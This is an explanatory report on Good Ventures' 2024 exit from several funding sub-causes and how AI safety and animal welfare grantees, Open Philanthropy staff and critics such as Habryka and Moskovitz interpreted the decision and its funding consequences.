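# Good Ventures' 2024 exit from several funding areas and how AI safety grantees read it

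## Who decides on Good Ventures' grants, and how much does AI safety depend on them?

Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. It funds global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and several other causes. It is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which is research and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. In June 2024 it announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, but did not publish a list of them. A large part of the AI safety field depended on its grants, so even people who had lost no funding had reason to ask what the decision meant for them.

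Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on research by two other organisations: GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and Open Philanthropy, which advises large donors across many causes. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that when she and Moskovitz began giving, most people told them to follow their passions, which did not get them far. Instead of hiring foundation staff, they set up a separate project with GiveWell, which they meant other donors to be able to use too. That project became Open Philanthropy, which has been independent of GiveWell since June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and took the name Coefficient Giving in late 2025. By early 2024 it had about 110 staff under its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Tuna and Moskovitz sat on its board.

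Many people in AI safety came to it through two overlapping networks, the rationality community and effective altruism. The rationality community formed around the web forum LessWrong, whose members study how to reason well and were writing about the dangers of AI long before the subject became respectable. Its institutions include Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The effective altruism movement tries to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) described Open Philanthropy as the largest funder of effective altruist organisations, but added that many of Open Philanthropy's programmes had little or nothing to do with the movement.

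### The path of a grant

Good Ventures takes no unsolicited requests, so an AI safety group that wanted its money had to go through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy usually had no application form, although some teams ran open calls for proposals. As Open Philanthropy described its procedure in early 2025, a staff member, often the programme officer for the field, began with a call of about an hour to see whether the project might fit.

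If it did, the investigator typically spent one to three months on the case, asking about planned activities, budget, likely difficulties and hoped-for results. Small or urgent grants could take a week, and complicated ones nine months or more. The applicant spent around two to ten hours on the process. An investigator who found the case strong then wrote it up for senior colleagues, and together they decided, often within a week or two, whether Open Philanthropy would recommend the grant. The organisation called this step "conditional approval", and it was in effect the decision on the application.

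The remaining steps were mostly administrative. Open Philanthropy's grants team collected the necessary details and sent a formal recommendation to the funding body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body made its legal checks, approved the grant and transferred the money. In 2023 this last stage took a median of 25 days for an American nonprofit and 52 for a university. The investigator then checked in about every six months, and renewals required a new investigation. On public grant pages, Open Philanthropy "recommended a grant of $846,265" to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, while Good Ventures "made" its grants.

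Good Ventures had the legal right to refuse a grant after Open Philanthropy recommended it, but it hardly ever did. Of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended by early 2025, over 99.5% went through, and most of the others failed because the grantee asked to cancel. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a description from 2026, gives the same rate, even though Good Ventures had by then withdrawn from several lines of work. The rate could stay that high because it covers only the grants that staff chose to put forward, and staff have little reason to put forward work they know a funder does not want. The figure is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy anticipated Good Ventures' wishes well, but poor evidence of how often those wishes decided the outcome.

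Because refusals were so rare, people in the field said "Open Philanthropy funds X" without losing any accuracy. *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a late 2024 exchange about what the phrase used to convey. It was between Luke Muehlhauser, a senior AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who posts as lukeprog, and a critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone. According to the critic, a recommendation used to mean that the project would get the money, and a decision not to recommend meant that most of the staff did not rate the project above the ones they recommended.

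Muehlhauser denied that the second inference had ever been safe, saying that the AI staff often disagreed about which grants cleared the bar and that nobody settled such questions by majority vote. The critic replied that, until late 2023, Open Philanthropy staff had told him it would be very strange for the organisation to reject a grant most of them thought substantially better than average. The two accounts are compatible, because colleagues can disagree about many borderline grants and still seldom reject one that most of them rate highly.

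### How much money, and whose

For a short time AI safety seemed to have a second donor of similar size. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded work on global catastrophic risks, chiefly AI and pandemics, through his Future Fund. He supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy, which expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. In late 2022 FTX collapsed, its fraud was exposed, and the fund shut down. Some grantees had made plans around promised grants they never received, or had to return money.

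Berger estimated that the collapse cut expected funding for the whole field by more than half. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that returns to giving are logarithmic, which means that halving total funding doubles what the next dollar achieves. It therefore invited applications from grantees affected by the collapse and planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough projects above its funding bar, which it had also raised. This was a sensible response, but it made the field more reliant on one couple's unstable fortune. The assets available to Open Philanthropy had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and by March 2024 they had recovered only half of the loss.

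In June 2024, Moskovitz commented under the forum post *An update from Good Ventures* that the arrival of FTX had felt like the beginning of plurality, and that once it was gone he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other donors.

The table shows how much Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has directed since then from all donors. The 2023 total comes from Berger's review of that year, and other donors' share in 2024 comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the 2025 totals and reports growth of over 50%, from which the approximate 2024 total is calculated. The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (around September 2026), and the projected 2026 total comes from *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*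 (Smith, 2026).

| Year | Total directed | From donors other than Good Ventures | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over $750 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | roughly $650–700 million (implied) | about 15% | $168 million |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | over $200 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for $2 billion | no figure | on track for over $1 billion |

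Good Ventures reports a lower figure for 2023 because it counts only its own money. It gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including $155 million for GiveWell's charities and related grants. Other donors may not explain the whole gap, since Berger dates serious work with them to 2024, and the two organisations may also count grants at different times. Good Ventures gave only about $4 million outside those recommendations that year, less than 1% of its total.

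In the late 2024 exchange, the critic and Muehlhauser disagreed about how much of the money Open Philanthropy advised came from Good Ventures. The critic said it was 95% or more. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own AI governance and policy team. According to Berger, other donors gave 15% of the 2024 total, which leaves 85% for Good Ventures and supports Muehlhauser on a plain count. But the critic wanted to discount money that other donors would have given anyway. He gave Open Philanthropy about half the credit for one large joint fund, and offered to bet that Good Ventures' adjusted share was over 90%. If the whole 15% is halved, that share is about 92%, which is below his estimate but just enough to win the bet. In 2025 other donors gave about a fifth of the total.

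People usually cite Benjamin Todd's December 2024 estimates of how much the AI safety field depends on Good Ventures for its income. Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had just helped to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn mainly funds. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at over half. Todd wrote that organisations that could get Good Ventures grants often received 80% of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". He also guessed that groups in categories that Good Ventures would not fund, or would not fully fund, had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money. That would put Good Ventures' share nearer to three quarters.

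These are rough numbers from someone with a good view of the applications, and he was writing to persuade other donors to step in. The amounts granted that year make them plausible, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund round he advised gave out a little over $19 million, which exceeded its target, while Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The newer figures can't be used to update his estimate, because they are totals rather than shares of the field's funding, and other donors' giving has grown too. Smith still credits Moskovitz and Tuna with most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away.

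### The founders take a larger part

For years, depending on this one couple meant in practice depending on the judgement of Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz wrote in the June 2024 comments that he had "deferred for a really long time". On 27 March 2024, Berger announced that the couple would be more involved. He said their involvement had come and gone since the organisation's earliest days, when getting a grant approved meant emailing Tuna. Tuna now wanted to engage more and Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy, so some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own would "reflect input from Cari and Dustin". Berger added that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants and does not ultimately control the couple's money, but that he expected them to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree.

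A grantee could easily have missed this, because it took up two paragraphs in the part of a long annual review about leadership changes and named no area of work that might be at risk. One reader noticed and asked Berger for concrete examples of the couple's influence. Three months later, in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, the same reader said they had received no answer.

Habryka dates the change earlier, arguing in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that from around mid-2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz's worries about his reputation restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Habryka ran an organisation that had depended on these grants, which gave him reason to watch closely but also a grievance. His dating fits Berger's notice, in which Berger described the couple's involvement as already under way.

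Moskovitz wrote that he did not have a controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board and that his apparent power came "from not having alternate funding sources". This is a fair description of Open Philanthropy, whose staff were free to recommend any grant to any funder. But in 2024 they had few other funders to turn to, at least for less conventional work, and the couple had complete control over Good Ventures' money. When Good Ventures announced its withdrawals that June, it said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

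After that, the phrase "Open Philanthropy funds X" was misleading. If the staff did not recommend a project, they might have thought it weak, or they might have liked it but known that Good Ventures would not fund it. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) confirmed that the foundation had told his team in advance that it was not the right funder for some kinds of political work. Recommendations had also become harder to interpret because Open Philanthropy was taking more proposals to other donors. According to the critic's reading of Muehlhauser's post, those donors turned down most of these proposals. Their approval rate was so far below the official 99.5% that the official figure presumably excludes proposals made to them.

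Muehlhauser agreed that people should drop the phrase, and said his own team was still getting used to avoiding it. Berger wrote in March 2025 that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of Open Philanthropy as a single funder deciding from the top down. He also warned that its public grants database, then almost a duplicate of Good Ventures' own, gave a less and less accurate picture of its work. The critic argued that an organisation planning its budget needed to find out what Good Ventures was likely to fund on Open Philanthropy's advice. Staff opinions, in the critic's view, still had some value as a guide to good projects, but less when they didn't lead to funding.

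## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024?

In a three-paragraph statement in June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures*, Good Ventures said it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. A sub-cause is part of a larger programme, as invertebrate welfare is part of farm animal welfare. The statement does not name the affected areas, grantees or grants. Good Ventures said the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the areas it already funded.

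Good Ventures said it had already told the "immediately affected" grantees, and it apologised to them. It said the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It said it was leaving these areas because its leaders had taken on more than they had time and energy for, and that the decision was its own rather than that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

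Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports scientific research on the lives of wild animals, also wrote in *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024) that Good Ventures was "requiring" Open Philanthropy to leave the field. An anonymous commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected, without naming a source, that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders had wanted to drop the areas too. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was looking for other donors to fund some of the same work.

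Good Ventures made no further grants in the areas it left, but Open Philanthropy's existing commitments remained in place. Wild Animal Initiative's grant of $2 million a year was due to run until the end of June 2026. Some groups also got an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to replace a departing funder. Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* reproduces the record of a $200,000 exit grant from July 2024.

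Berger shared the statement on the forum with his own notes. One new cause that Good Ventures would not take on, he wrote, was digital minds research, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring it. He also announced a higher bar for recommending any grant that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning its leaders' time, energy and attention rather than its money.

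The higher bar could affect more grantees than the exits, because it also applied in areas Good Ventures continued to fund. Berger expected his staff to face more constraints on what they could fund. A commenter predicted that staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and called this a huge shift. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said "huge" was a judgement call.

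### Reconstructing the list

Readers of Berger's post asked for a list of the affected areas so that small donors and people starting new organisations would know where money would be short. Five months later there was still no public list, according to the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (November 2024), which invited grantees to report their losses.

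The Navigation Fund, a foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, planned to support the affected animal groups through 2026. According to a commenter on Wild Animal Initiative's update, the fund had not named them all because at least one group thought the publicity would harm its reputation. The commenter suggested working out most of the names by listing the groups that had received recurring grants from Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme and removing those that worked on farmed vertebrates.

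The evidence on funding for animal work is good because several grantees wrote about their own income. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a representative of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported that Good Ventures had withdrawn from work on both farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, confirmed that its grant would end in 2025. The Arthropoda Foundation, which was formed to help fund scientists who study insect welfare, said it had not yet replaced all the money from Good Ventures.

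Rethink Priorities' representative wrote that funding from the two areas had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, but Wild Animal Initiative said that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for wild animal welfare. Both would be right if the grants had been for work on invertebrates, since Rethink Priorities has recently published on shrimp and insects.

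For AI safety, the fullest public list is Todd's, from December 2024. He sorted the work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding into four groups of his own devising:

- many think tanks that lean Republican, including the Foundation for American Innovation;
- "post-alignment" causes, meaning problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people intended, such as digital sentience and how to regulate explosive growth;
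- the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme for high school students;
- high school outreach, such as the organisation Non-trivial.

Todd was well placed to notice which groups were short of money, but he did not say how he knew Good Ventures' rules. He may have inferred some of his categories from the groups that lacked grants, and Good Ventures might have categorized them differently.

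Lightcone's first-hand account confirms part of the third category. In his appeal for donations, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would not accept future recommendations to fund Lightcone. He said Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for "rationality community building", even when most of the benefit went to AI safety researchers outside that community. He found the exact limits "confusing and unclear" and thought people were still working them out. His account makes Todd's report about the other organisations he named more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

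Unlike shrimp welfare, the rationality community is a sub-cause defined by people rather than by subject. Lightcone worked mainly on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but it lost support because of the community it served. A group near the edge of that community therefore could not tell from its research topic alone whether it was still eligible. Habryka complained in June 2024 that the policy was closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions than to a shorter list of priorities. Moskovitz answered that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed".

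Part of Lightcone's loss of funding came before the 2024 exit. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy had therefore decided in 2023 to stop funding that other work, and only the later loss of the remaining support can be part of the exit that Good Ventures announced in June 2024.

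It is less clear who made the decision about high school outreach. The head of Leaf, an organisation that works with high school students, wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Open Philanthropy had adopted a policy against community-building grants focused on high school students or minors. Todd attributed the same withdrawal to Good Ventures. Leaf was short of money, but its account does not show that the policy was part of the June decision.

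The table combines these accounts into a list as of the end of 2024.

| Area | What happened | Who reported it | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Exited | Wild Animal Initiative; grant record copied by Longterm Wiki | High: a grantee's own account and a recorded exit grant |
| Farmed shrimp and insects | Exited | Rethink Priorities, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Arthropoda Foundation | High: three grantees describing their own funding |
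| Digital minds | Refused as a new area | Berger; Todd | High for the refusal; low for how much existing money went |
| Rationality community | Exited, with unclear edges | Habryka; Todd | High for Lightcone; medium for the other groups |
| Right-of-center think tanks | Closed to some kinds of AI policy work | Todd; Muehlhauser | High that a limit existed; low for where it lay |
| High school outreach | Ended | Leaf; Todd | High that funding ended; medium that this was part of the 2024 exit |
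| Regulation of explosive growth | Reportedly ended | Todd | Low: one second-hand report |
| Gene editing | Reportedly ended | A commenter under Berger's post | Low: no source given, and the scope is unclear |

Muehlhauser's confirmation is credible because he led the team concerned, but people disagree about how much conservative work the limit covered. The table has no entry from global health. Good Ventures may not have stopped funding anything there, or the affected grantees may not have posted on these forums.

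### Other reasons for having no grant

A group could lack a Good Ventures grant for several reasons, each with different implications for its work and prospects. Once people knew that Good Ventures had closed some areas in 2024, they could easily assume that the exit was the reason in every case.

Wild animal welfare is a clear example of an area that Good Ventures funded and then left. The decision covered the whole area, however highly Open Philanthropy's staff rated the work, so a better application would not have helped. Wild Animal Initiative said several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective.

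Good Ventures mainly refused to enter digital minds research as a new area. Todd listed it among the work that Good Ventures had stopped funding, and Rethink Priorities' representative thought the organisation had lost significant money for digital sentience because of the change, but called this "speculative". Berger, who knew what his staff had recommended, described the subject as a potential new focus area. There was no established programme to close, though some organisations may still have lost money they expected, or small grants made under another programme.

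Other applicants fell below the funding bar because Open Philanthropy judged their work less promising than other uses of the money. Todd's example is most work in agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals. He thought some of this work might deserve support from other donors, since Open Philanthropy could be wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was known for this kind of research and also belonged to the rationality community, so Open Philanthropy could have turned it down for either reason.

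Todd also gave several practical reasons for a group to have no grant, or too small a one:

- Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He guessed that there were more than 20 of them.
- Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns.
- Nuclear security was not one of Open Philanthropy's official cause areas, because on average it looked less cost-effective than direct spending on AI.
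- Open Philanthropy had trouble hiring grantmakers for technical AI safety, so it probably gave too little even to nonprofits it did support, such as FAR AI.
- Its staff could easily miss small new organisations, grants to individuals and requests that needed a quick answer.

Todd's post also suggests two well-known organisations to donors. METR, which tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, had not received Open Philanthropy funding recently, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group led by Dan Hendrycks, was not receiving any. Todd gave no reason in either case and put neither organisation in the categories that Good Ventures had left, so their lack of funding is not evidence that Good Ventures had stopped funding their areas of work.

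Outsiders often guessed at the reasons. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, someone involved with the grant platform Manifund said that Open Philanthropy had never funded it, the prediction market Manifold or the forecasting conference Manifest. The commenter speculated that Open Philanthropy had at first found them too hard to assess, and later saw them as a risk to its reputation because of speakers at Manifest. This may be correct, but the three had no Open Philanthropy grants to lose in 2024.

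Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that most of the guesses he had come across about why Open Philanthropy declined to fund someone were wrong. He was in a position to know, but readers couldn't check his claim. Berger's higher bar also made it harder to tell why a project had been turned down. Before, projects fell below the bar mostly because staff expected them to do less good per dollar. Afterwards, a project could also fall below it because it would take up too much of Good Ventures' attention.

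### How much money is 5%?

Good Ventures did not say how much the sub-causes had been receiving, but its 5% limit gives a ceiling. Rounded totals for 2023, first for Good Ventures' own giving and then for all the money that Berger counted at Open Philanthropy, give:

- 5% of $600 million = $30 million a year
- 5% of $750 million = $37.5 million a year

The lower figure is the better guide, because the statement refers to Good Ventures' own grantmaking. The real amount could be well below both figures. Wild Animal Initiative received $2 million a year, the New York University programme around $200,000, and LessWrong and Lightcone's new projects about $1.3 million. Those add up to $3.5 million, roughly a tenth of the ceiling. Grants to the shrimp, insect, high school and other rationality groups would add an unknown amount.

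The $30 million ceiling is small for a foundation of this size but large for AI safety. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in all of 2024, so the ceiling is between 60% and 75% of that. The second limit, less than 10% of any focus area, also allows a large loss, since a tenth of Open Philanthropy's 2024 commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding is almost $17 million. If Good Ventures had cut close to that limit in its AI work, replacing the money would have taken most of a second Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

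A cut that is a small percentage of Good Ventures' giving can still take away most of a small field's income. The $2 million a year for Wild Animal Initiative was about a third of 1% of Good Ventures' giving, but around half of the charity's budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project got 80–90% of its funding from Good Ventures.

A field's share of a funder's budget is the field's total income multiplied by the share the funder provides, divided by the funder's budget. Suppose a field receives $5 million a year, 80% of it from a foundation that gives away $600 million a year. The foundation's $4 million is about 0.7% of its giving. The foundation could stop funding seven such fields, each of which would lose 80% of its income, and truthfully say that it had cut less than 5% of its giving.

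The 5% also leaves out money that Good Ventures had never started to pay. It doesn't count the refusal to fund digital minds research as a new area, or any grant that the higher bar later ruled out. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy's support for its field to keep growing, perhaps to include a field trial of wildlife contraception and a research consortium across several universities. Those plans lost their most likely funder, and the 5% doesn't include that loss either.

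Todd estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, the funding bar was 1.5 to 3 times higher for organisations that Good Ventures would not fund or would fund only in part. If so, the fund was turning down projects that looked at least 1.5 times as good per dollar as others that could still get a grant. His estimate covers groups that lacked money for any of the reasons he listed, so the 2024 exit accounts for only part of the difference.

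## Why did Good Ventures narrow its giving?

The official explanation was that Good Ventures' leaders had run out of time and energy. In the comments under Berger's post, Moskovitz added that he lacked conviction about some of the areas, that he felt responsible for whatever he paid for, and that some of the work harmed the image of effective altruism. None of these reasons alone explains why Good Ventures left these particular areas. The explanation that fits best is Moskovitz's own statement that it had pulled back from areas with "low conviction + highest pain potential." He insisted that the pain included more than damage to his reputation.

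Moskovitz later deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some other people's. His authorship is still reasonably clear, because a saved copy of his profile shows several of the comments under his name, and people who replied to or quoted the other comments at the time usually named him. The comments give his own reasons, which Tuna may not have fully shared.

### Limited bandwidth

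*An update from Good Ventures* traces the problem to fast growth. The foundation had added many focus areas in a couple of years while working towards a "spend-down" rate of giving, which is fast enough to use up a fortune. It had not planned for the attention each new area would need.

This explanation seems at first to conflict with how little the couple had to do for a typical grant once Open Philanthropy's staff had investigated it. One reader asked why digital minds research would take up more bandwidth than technical AI safety, and thought the talk of bandwidth sounded like a euphemism. Another asked why the couple, who already delegated so much to Open Philanthropy, could not delegate these burdens too.

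Besides working hours, the limits Moskovitz had in mind included energy, attention, stress and political influence, all "more finite than capital". While Good Ventures was expanding, he wrote, money had felt almost infinite, and they had assumed everything else was too. Much of the burden came after a grant, when people wanted him to explain or defend it. He said critics debated the boundaries of his decisions in private messages as well as in the comments, and he declined to explain individual decisions partly because details gave them more to attack.

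The discussion is some evidence that he was right about this burden. According to one commenter, he spent hours answering criticism of a change that affected less than 5% of Good Ventures' grantmaking. He then said he would stop because he felt incapable of being heard correctly.

Limited bandwidth explains why Good Ventures wanted to fund fewer areas, but not why it dropped the ones it did. For example, the couple's national political work made Moskovitz anxious about retribution, and he called it "a stressful side hustle", but they continued because he believed in it.

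### Conviction

Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of a burden he was less willing to bear. He had thought about it for a long time and was still not convinced that the money would do more for insects than for chickens, cows or pigs. He thought he could be convinced, but would rather hand the area to someone who felt strongly about it. The sums were small but growing, and the farm animal programme was taking on more and more small areas like it. According to a reply to a worried reader, the total farm animal budget would stay the same, with the money moving to other work within it. The exit from insect welfare therefore looks like ordinary priority-setting.

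Weak conviction can be reconciled with Good Ventures' assurance that the decision did not reflect the value of the work. Moskovitz wrote that he generally believed all the areas were valuable "in expectation", meaning on average across possible outcomes. A funder can accept such an estimate from his advisers and still not feel able to argue for the grant himself. Moskovitz had worked this way for years, but it became harder as the areas multiplied, because he felt less able to argue for each one further afield.

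His confidence in the estimates had fallen too. He wrote that they had started by trying to "take a scalpel to the problem", but that he could not connect his first impressions of grants with their results well enough for this to work. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust by default, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. This answers the question about delegation, since he would have been delegating to people whose judgement he doubted. The official statement does not mention any loss of trust in the staff.

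Moskovitz gave different reasons for digital minds research. He said that he regarded digital minds as within the circle of moral concern and that the work would not cost much to fund at this stage. But he wanted a funder who would also take on the intellectual and communications work, and he already felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety" at Good Ventures.

### Responsibility for what he paid for

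Moskovitz said he stopped funding the rationality community because he no longer wanted to be responsible for it, even if supporting it seemed to have positive expected value. Effective altruists usually treat expected value as the main test of a grant. If Moskovitz meant his explanation literally, a better estimate of Lightcone's impact could not have won back its funding.

Moskovitz complained that everyone else had framed the debate as one about reputation, when he cared about what he was responsible for. He no longer wanted to wake up to find someone he loathed on a platform he had paid for. He did not name the person or the platform. When a commenter suggested that he simply did not want to fund things he didn't endorse, he replied that this was only part of his thinking.

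He had held a similar view before the argument began. In *Works in Progress*, an essay he published in February 2024, he called utilitarianism an intellectual guide but wrote that duties must also shape how people act. His example was that he obeys the law without working out each time whether breaking it would do more good. The essay announced no cuts, but it makes it less likely that he invented the argument from responsibility in June to answer critics.

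Moskovitz specifically objected to "decoupling", the habit of judging a claim separately from its social associations and the person making it. People in the rationality community value this because it lets them examine unpopular ideas. He thought it had become "a kind of purity test" that brought in people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. He added that he could not choose the effective altruism community's norms but could choose whether to support them.

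Habryka called this a poor description. He said rationalists don't dismiss everything a person says because of one shunned opinion, but they are very selective about whom they come to respect. Another commenter thought LessWrong was not very provocative, about the same as the Effective Altruism Forum. They were partly arguing about different things, because a community can be selective about lasting respect and still give speakers a platform that a donor would hate to have paid for.

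In early 2025 Moskovitz again raised the problem of being held responsible for people he could not control. He said people on the social network Bluesky were blaming effective altruists for the dismantling of the American foreign aid agency, because one or two people from the movement seemed to have joined the effort. He could withdraw funding only after the fact, and doing so would badly damage his standing in the community. The person he was replying to may have been right that most effective altruists would never have considered this Open Philanthropy's responsibility, but the criticism that bothered Moskovitz came from outside the movement.

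### The dispute over "PR risk"

Many readers nevertheless concluded that Good Ventures was protecting its image, and one of Moskovitz's own comments encouraged them. Habryka had offered two guesses about the decision:

- "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and the couple did not think the areas were valuable;
- the couple had strong opinions about work that could harm their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them.

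Moskovitz rejected the first guess and said the second was "basically right", though he thought the harm fell on the movement and its brand as well as on the couple. He gave the example of digital minds research, which could lead people to think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

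Readers took this as confirmation that reputation was the main motive. Moskovitz then retracted the comment in a note beneath it, writing that readers had universally misunderstood what he was affirming. He said he had read the words after "or" in Habryka's second guess as extending the point beyond reputation. Habryka said he had not meant public relations alone either.

One reader told Moskovitz that his earlier and later comments seemed to give two different rationales, and that it was reasonable for people to have focused on the first. This criticism is fair, because a cost to a movement's "brand" is a reputational cost, and the *Terminator* example is about how the public sees AI safety, although Moskovitz denied that it concerned reputation. Reputation remains part of the explanation despite his withdrawal, and he continued to mention it, writing that he couldn't divorce himself from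 responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". He objected to treating it as the whole explanation.

The press coverage supports him on that point. A commenter searched for recent criticism of effective altruism and found that most or all of it was about FTX, billionaire philanthropy in general, or areas Good Ventures would still fund, especially catastrophic risk from AI. The one possible exception was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford bought as a conference venue with an Open Philanthropy grant. The search was quick, but nobody in the discussion produced a strong counterexample. If Good Ventures had been concerned only with bad press, it would have cut its AI work first, but it wanted to give that work more attention.

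Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention and said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. In other words, dropping some sources of trouble would help even if the largest remained. The reply is coherent, but it assumes that the dropped areas would have caused trouble later. Wild animal and shrimp welfare had apparently attracted little hostile coverage.

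Habryka answered that there would also be less positive attention. He argued that unusual work of this kind had helped attract other major donors: Tallinn, McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and suspected that a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question. McCaleb's foundation stepped in to support the animal groups, which shows that he valued their work but not that it had first attracted him.

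Moskovitz's attitude to other donors is a better test of his motives. He said he hoped a wider group of donors would fund everything and share the work of defending it. One commenter pointed out that new funders might be less careful about the movement's image, and that news articles would call a place like Lighthaven, Lightcone's event venue in Berkeley, an effective altruist venue whoever paid for it. If Moskovitz had mainly wanted to protect that image, he should have hoped that nobody would fund the controversial work. His answer fits a wish to stop carrying the responsibility himself much better than a wish to suppress the work.

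### Habryka's blacklist reading

Habryka accused Good Ventures of blacklisting methods, associations and conclusions. He based this on an email he had received and on what he had heard elsewhere. He acknowledged that he did not know the full list, so his evidence was strongest for Lightcone.

He worried about the research as well as the money. He argued that people studied digital minds because of what they expected to happen with AI, and that their findings could affect technical choices about how to control it. He thought the subject was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers could reach, and that funders should look at whether people reasoned consistently, made accurate predictions and had a record of useful work. He asked Moskovitz to evaluate Lightcone's effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do it.

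Moskovitz answered that he did not have time to know everyone in the community, and that this was the problem. His concession about "broad strokes" came in this reply, and amounted to admitting that the rule would shut out some work for reasons unrelated to its quality, because finer distinctions had failed. He did not agree that Good Ventures was policing conclusions, but he accepted that his decisions were having an unintended chilling effect. Habryka called the explanation reasonable. He still thought the announcement should have made clearer how much the policy resembled a blacklist, but said he would not have called it lying.

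"Blacklist" is a harsh but largely accurate description of the rule for the rationality community, since an organisation could not regain eligibility by showing that it reduced AI risk. The word fits insect welfare badly, because Moskovitz had compared insects with other animals and preferred to help the others. Digital minds research falls between the two. In his *Terminator* example, he objected to what people might associate with the topic, but he also said he had no time for it and wanted someone else to pay.

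### Could an independent regranter have solved the problem?

All these burdens were heavier because there was no other funder of similar size. Moskovitz thought the movement was becoming less appealing to other donors just as he was growing tired of deferring to others, and that the two were related. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had made matters worse by discouraging his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme he designed for additional donors to use. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it. He accepted a lot of responsibility for the time and energy lost in the short run, but expected the search for new funders to be strongly positive in the long run.

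A commenter proposed that Good Ventures create another funder by making one large grant to a regranter, a legally independent organisation that would choose its own grantees. The regranter could spend everything quickly and close, or pay out a little each year. If it funded something strange, Good Ventures could say that the point of the grant had been to give up control.

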